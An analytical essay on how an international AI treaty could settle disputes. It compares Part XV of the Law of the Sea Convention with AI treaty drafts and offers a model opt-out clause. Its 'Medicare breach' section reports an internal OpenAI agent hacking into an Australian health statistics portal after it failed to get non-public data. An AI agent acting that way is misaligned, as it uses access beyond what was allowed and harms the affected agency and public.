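| Text | Who can start a procedure? | Does the result bind? | What is excluded? | How fast is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part XV, for comparison | Any party, alone | Yes | Some fisheries and research disputes; four subjects if a state opts out | Weeks for interim orders, often years for a final ruling |
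| Council of Europe convention | The parties must agree on a method | Only if they choose a binding method | Defence; parties need not apply it to national security | No deadline |
| Draft with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Any party, alone | The Council can require monitoring or surrender of hardware | No subject | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain; no deadline for a ruling |
| Scher and colleagues | Any party, alone, but inspections need consensus on the Council | As above | No subject, but sensitive sites may get less intrusive inspections | As above |
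| Miotti | The parties must consult and agree on a method | Only if they choose a binding method | No subject | No deadline |

### Has anyone proposed the Convention's design for AI?

None of these texts combines advance consent to binding rulings, a choice of courts and a closed list of subjects that a state may exclude. There is also no known proposal to use that combination for AI. One may exist in a law journal or an unpublished government paper, since there has been little systematic work on how AI treaties should handle disputes.

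The gap probably reflects different purposes. The MIRI drafts are meant to stop a dangerous training run before it finishes, so they borrow from arms control, where inspectors and a council usually matter more than judges. The Council of Europe's convention comes from human rights law, where most complaints are brought by individuals against a government. Part XV was meant to address the problem of states interpreting a long and vague treaty in their own favor.

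An AI treaty could face that problem too. Even under the MIRI drafts, governments could disagree in good faith about, for example, which research "materially" advances towards superintelligence. A technical body would interpret the research rules under both drafts, but a state that disagreed with it would have no independent court to turn to.

Villalobos and Maas warn that proposals for AI institutions often rest on light analogies and may copy institutions that do not fit. That criticism could apply equally to borrowing from the Chemical Weapons Convention or the law of the sea.

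## How would an AI treaty with opt-outs work, and where would it fail?

Suppose a group of states agreed to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. Each government would also have to declare its large computing sites, admit inspectors, and take reasonable steps to stop firms' AI agents from breaking into other states' systems. The illustrative dispute clause below follows the pattern of Part XV. No government has proposed it.

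1. If two parties disagree about the interpretation or application of this treaty and do not settle the matter within 30 days, either may take it to a court or tribunal, whose decision binds both.
2. A party may declare that it accepts the International Court of Justice, the treaty's own standing tribunal, or arbitration. If both sides have accepted the same forum, the case goes there. If they share more than one, the claimant chooses. If they share none, the case goes to arbitration.
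3. A party may declare that it does not accept binding settlement of disputes concerning (a) military AI activities or (b) the work of intelligence services. It may exclude nothing else, and it may not sue over a subject it has excluded. The court or tribunal decides whether an exclusion applies.
4. Either side may take an excluded dispute to a conciliation commission, which reports within 60 days. The report does not bind.
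5. No exclusion covers disputes about the core duties: to declare computing sites, to admit inspectors on the treaty's terms, and to report serious AI accidents to the affected state within 72 hours.

The first three paragraphs largely copy the Convention. Paragraph 4 goes further, because the Convention offers no compulsory conciliation for military disputes. Paragraph 5 is also new, since an exclusion for military activities under Article 298 can defeat a claim under any article. Paragraph 5 covers only accidents because no government would report its own spying.

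The opt-out clause still needs a rule on timing, or a government could opt out the day before a lawsuit, as it can under the Law of the Sea Convention. Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang cite a 1990 convention on migrant workers that lets a state refuse binding settlement only when it signs or joins. That may be too strict for AI, because governments cannot know which uses will be sensitive in five years. Requiring six months' notice of an opt-out would be a reasonable compromise.

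| Dispute | Defendant has not opted out | Defendant has made both exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected training run above the cap at a defence site | Tribunal can rule on the run | Probably only conciliation on the run, but a tribunal can rule on whether the defendant declared the site and admitted inspectors |
| Refused inspection | Tribunal can rule | Tribunal can rule |
| A firm's AI agent breaks into another state's system | Tribunal can rule | Tribunal can rule, unless the agent was doing military or intelligence work; it can rule on late reporting of an accident in any case |

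### A suspected training run at a defence site

A government learns from satellite images and an informant that a rival's defence ministry has trained a model above the cap. If the rival has not opted out, the government can ask a tribunal to find a breach and order the ministry to delete the model. The tribunal would have to establish how many computing operations the training run used, probably from records that only the ministry holds.

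If the rival has excluded military disputes, the tribunal must first decide whether the dispute is military. A dispute over a model trained to guide missiles clearly would be, but one over a general-purpose model that the ministry also lends to hospitals might not. After the Kerch Strait case, a tribunal would probably consider what the machines were doing as well as who owned them.

If the exclusion applies, the claimant can still get conciliation. It can also frame its claims to avoid the exclusion, as the Philippines did. For example, it can sue over whether its rival declared the site and let inspectors in. A finding that the ministry had hidden a large computing site would embarrass the rival, but it would not prove that a run exceeded the cap, and the ministry could keep the model.

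If the two leading AI powers both opted out, neither could get a ruling on the other's military runs.

### A refused inspection

In the second dispute, guards at a data centre turn inspectors away, citing classified work. The tribunal can hear this case even if the defendant has opted out, because admitting inspectors is a core duty. The case is also much easier to prove, because the judges need to know only what access the treaty required, whether the inspectors got it, and whether the treaty allowed the excuse.

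*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation. It adds that other states could presume the refusing state was hiding a more serious breach, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The first idea suits a court well, but the presumption is riskier because a government with a lawful secret programme might also refuse.

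A detailed access rule would reduce that risk. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues give inspectors supervised access to training data, with a log of who saw what, and forbid them to remove data or storage devices. A government that refused even this would have trouble arguing that it was only protecting secrets.

Without paragraph 5, the defendant would argue that any dispute about a defence site concerns military activities. It might lose, but the argument could take a year or more, and by then an inspection would be of little use.

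Inspections also have to reach sites that a government has not declared. *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* points out that basic inspections can miss facilities that a state improperly fails to declare. It cites Iraq, whose reactor Israel bombed in 1981 because Israel trusted neither Iraq's reports nor the international inspections. An AI treaty would therefore need a right to inspect suspected sites, and accepting those inspections would have to be a core duty.

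### The Medicare breach

The third dispute is based on a real incident. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

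OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach. It wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, but that OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

If Australia and the United States had both been parties to the imagined treaty, Australia could have made two claims against the United States. The first, for late reporting, would depend on when the 72 hours begin. If they begin when the government learns of an accident, the United States might not have been late. The treaty should therefore count the 72 hours from when the developer discovers the accident, and require governments to make their firms report in time.

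Australia was also slow. OpenAI emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff noticed the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Each government should name a contact point that is staffed at all hours.

The second claim is that the United States failed to prevent the breach. According to Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, general international law arguably requires states to exercise care when they allow AI agents in their territory. But it does not directly attribute an agent's actions to a state, and states usually answer only for foreseeable harm. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes to treat an agent's actions as those of the state that deploys it, but sets aside agents that private companies deploy. The imagined treaty covers those agents through its duty to take reasonable steps. A tribunal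 would ask what rules the United States had for testing agents with internet access. A second breach of this kind would be easier to call foreseeable than the first.

Neither exclusion would help the United States, because the agent belonged to a private company and was doing civilian research. The clause handles this kind of dispute best, but Australia might not have used it, because a government would hesitate to sue its closest ally over a breach with minor direct effects. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as calling the breach "completely unacceptable" but describing its direct implications as minor.

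Australia turned to domestic law instead. It plans to create a safety regulator that could penalise firms for failing to report incidents quickly, and officials are considering a new offence for companies that fail to prevent their models from causing harm. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had technically broken no law. A domestic regulator can act against a firm without accusing an ally, but it may struggle to get logs from a company on another continent. A treaty could oblige the company's home government to help obtain them.

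### Are the excluded subjects the edge of the treaty or its centre?

Under the Law of the Sea Convention, a state can exclude disputes over boundaries and military activities and still face a tribunal over navigation, pollution, detained ships and much else. But rival powers would want an AI treaty largely because they fear each other's military and strategic use of AI, so an exclusion for those uses could remove the disputes that the treaty exists to settle.

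Past treaties give this objection some support. Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang surveyed 236 treaties and found that 178 had a dispute clause. Of those, 140 let one side start a third-party procedure (sometimes only conciliation) without the other's consent. Most of the disarmament treaties did not allow this. Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang note that these treaties impose heavy obligations and are especially likely to cause disputes, so governments seem to avoid courts there because the stakes are high.

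However, the danger may not come mainly from armies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the prominent role of non-state actors among the objections to copying nuclear institutions for AI. Here that role is an advantage, because an exclusion for military activities removes fewer disputes if private firms do most of the risky work. The agent in the Medicare breach belonged to a company, so the exclusion would not have covered the resulting dispute.

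The exclusion is also a smaller loss than it looks, because a state that opted out would still have to obey the cap, and its rivals could still inspect its sites and impose sanctions.

Which side is right depends on the treaty's purpose. If the treaty mainly sets safety and reporting rules for firms, the excluded subjects are peripheral to it. If it is meant to stop any government from training models above a cap, they are central, because a government could move a forbidden training run into its defence ministry. In that case, the drafters would have to add the cap to the core duties in paragraph 5.

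Governments might accept that if they were frightened enough. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that states care less about preserving their sovereignty when they believe strongly in a shared danger, and points to the inspections under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. However, that treaty requires inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, and in an AI treaty the United States and China would be in the position of the nuclear powers.

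### One model, civilian and military users

An exclusion for "military AI activities" could cover almost every large training run or almost none. A hospital and an army can use the same model on the same day, and while a firm is still training the model, nobody may know who will use it. Military activity can be hard to identify even at sea, where a warship is visibly different from a fishing boat. Arbitrators have not yet decided when the Kerch Strait encounter stopped being military.

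Classifying AI data centres as military facilities could make this worse. Scher and colleagues mention that some agreements might prefer to do so because of the threat the centres could pose. Under the clause as it stands, that would give a government a good argument that no tribunal may examine what happens in any of them.

One remedy is to define the exclusion by activity rather than by owner or possible use. Paragraph 3(a) could read:

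> disputes about the use of an AI system to operate weapons or to plan or conduct military operations. Training a model is not a military activity merely because armed forces own the site, pay for the work or may later use the model.

Under this wording, a tribunal could hear a case about a training run above the cap at a defence site, but not one about how an army used the model in battle. Defence ministries would dislike this, since how they train a model may be as secret as how they use it, and some states might refuse to join. But an exclusion for all military training would block cases about the runs that other parties most want to check.

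Another approach is physical separation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, so that inspectors can watch them closely without learning other secrets. Scher and colleagues similarly ask governments not to house AI chips with unrelated computers. They cite the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms, which banned intercontinental missiles from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier. Separation protects secrets but doesn't show what a model is for, so it works better as an aid to inspectors than as a legal test.

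The drafters can also leave judges less to interpret by setting numerical limits. Scher and colleagues prefer such limits because they prevent arguments over vague words, and cite the 1974 cap of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests. Whether a training run exceeds a numerical limit does not depend on whether its purpose is military. This somewhat weakens the case for a court, because the remaining disputes would mostly be about facts, which inspectors are better placed than judges to settle.

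### Secret evidence

Both sides can see many of the facts in a dispute at sea, as they could in the Kerch Strait. In an AI case, the evidence would be code, training data and computer logs, which the defendant controls and has good reasons to hide from rivals. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets.

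Baker and colleagues divide the technical problem into two parts. Inspectors have to check that a state used its known chips as it claims, and that it has no hidden ones. The researchers describe six largely independent methods:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
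- national intelligence

States could probably get around the first three until researchers solve several open problems. The other three are available sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

A court could use some of these methods more easily than others. Baker and colleagues note that outsiders find it hard to verify what an intelligence agency reports. If a government accused its rival based on an intercepted message, the judges would have to trust the accuser or ask for sources the accuser would not reveal. Claimants can have secrets too, as when Australia did not publish the full review that followed the Medicare breach and Albanese suggested national security was the reason.

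Expert fact-finding would help. Two governments can already ask a panel under Annex VIII of the Convention to establish facts conclusively, but only if both agree. An AI treaty could let either government request such an inquiry. Three specialists would examine the records at the site and answer one question, such as whether a run exceeded the cap. The tribunal would receive their answer and a description of their method, but not the code.

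*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility that AI systems could do such a review without revealing the information to anyone. Both sides would first have to trust the reviewing system, which may be as hard as trusting the experts.

If a defendant refused to admit the experts, the tribunal could treat the refusal as evidence against the defendant. False records would be harder to deal with, because the experts might certify them. The tribunal could judge only the evidence it received, so its rulings on the cap could be no more reliable than the monitoring.

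### Years of litigation, months of progress

The coastal rights case between Ukraine and Russia took more than nine years. By contrast, Finke puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months and reports that the fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months. By the time arbitrators ruled on a training run, the model would be obsolete and the cap might have changed several times.

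The run itself can be much shorter still. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, a common type, would need two years to reach their cap of 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 10,000 of these chips would need about 28 hours, so no court could stop the run before it finished. The researchers think intelligence services can probably find data centres with roughly 10,000 chips or more.

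A higher cap would give judges more time. If the cap were 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher, even 100,000 H100 chips would need almost four months to reach it. ITLOS has issued interim orders in about six weeks, fast enough to interrupt such a run. The choice of cap therefore partly determines whether a court can prevent a breach or only respond to one.

A slow ruling can still be useful when the dispute is about what the treaty means. Questions such as what counts as a reasonable step to control an AI agent will outlast any AI model. A judgment issued after three years would be too late for the breach that led to it, but it could guide every government afterwards.

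For urgent cases, the treaty's standing tribunal could keep a few judges on call with the power to issue interim orders within 72 hours. An order could require a government to preserve its logs, pause a training run, or keep a finished model switched off until experts had checked it. Preserving logs takes little effort, so the judges could order it on limited evidence. A state could use baseless complaints to delay a rival's training run, so the tribunal could demand stronger evidence for a pause, limit it to two weeks, and make the complaining state pay compensation if the complaint was groundless.

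Inspectors could act faster than judges. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the treaty's technical body could order a pause when monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. A court could review the order afterwards. This arrangement suits AI better than the Convention's, under which states normally have to go to a tribunal to stop each other.

A government might also leave the treaty before it lost a case. Finke recommends that states be able to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, so that they can respond if an outsider starts to catch up. Any arbitration would probably take longer than four months. The treaty should therefore provide that a case continues even if a party withdraws partway through, although a government that has left is unlikely to obey the ruling.

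### A treaty among two or three powers

Because the Convention has so many parties, a state that ignores a ruling can expect widespread criticism. In a treaty between only the United States and China, the winner of a case could do little except retaliate or leave, and it could have done either without a judgment. Finke argues that even in a larger agreement, parties that could not physically halt each other's AI projects would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with others, and he is unsure that they would.

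A small treaty would also have trouble filling its tribunal. If one side refused to appoint arbitrators, as China did in the South China Sea case, someone else would have to choose them. Two rivals would have to agree in advance on a person they both trusted to do this.

Wide membership has not guaranteed compliance with the Law of the Sea Convention, since China still rejects the South China Sea award. Two powers may have a stronger reason to comply with an AI treaty than they would if many states joined, because each knows that the other can abandon the cap if it does not comply.

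The United States and the Soviet Union relied on this and never used a court. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how they watched each other by satellite and later added data exchanges and inspections. They took complaints to joint consultative bodies. According to UNIDIR, these bodies resolved many technical problems, but success often depended on politics. Two AI powers could reasonably start with such a body. It might have trouble resolving a serious accusation when relations were bad and neither side wanted to concede anything.

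A wider membership would help by giving disputes more than two interested parties. States without large AI industries could join, accept the same core duties, and have the right to sue over a hidden site or a refused inspection even if the breach had not harmed them directly. But membership can also be lopsided. Finke's example is an agreement between the NATO states and China, in which China would face a large alliance and might expect to be the target of every complaint.

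### Letting firms into court

The model clause covers only disputes between states, although firms hold much of the evidence and do much of the work. Australia could not have used the clause to sue OpenAI, and OpenAI could not have used it to challenge an order to pause a training run.

A modest solution is to let governments bring claims for their companies. Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang reproduce such a clause from the 1998 Tampere Convention on telecommunications in disasters. If an aid organisation has a dispute with a country it is helping, the organisation's home state can take over the claim. Such a clause helps a firm with a grievance, but not a country that wants to hold a foreign firm to account.

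The Convention's Seabed Disputes Chamber is a fuller model, because mining companies and the seabed regulator can sue each other there. An AI treaty could create a similar chamber and require governments to license any training run above a certain size. To get a licence, a firm would have to accept the chamber's jurisdiction, keep its logs for several years and report accidents directly to the states affected. Australia could then have asked the chamber to order OpenAI to hand over its records, without accusing the United States of a breach.

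Firms would get some protection in return. The chamber could check whether inspectors had followed a fair procedure, as the seabed chamber did for two mining contractors in July 2026. It should probably not decide whether a model is too dangerous to train, because judges know less about that than the technical body.

Licensing would not reach a firm that trained its models in a country outside the treaty. The seabed system already has this problem with The Metals Company, which has applied for American permits. The AI treaty's members could refuse to sell chips to such a firm or to let it do business in their markets. That would put pressure on a firm that needed those chips and customers, but much less on one with a large home market and its own supply of chips.
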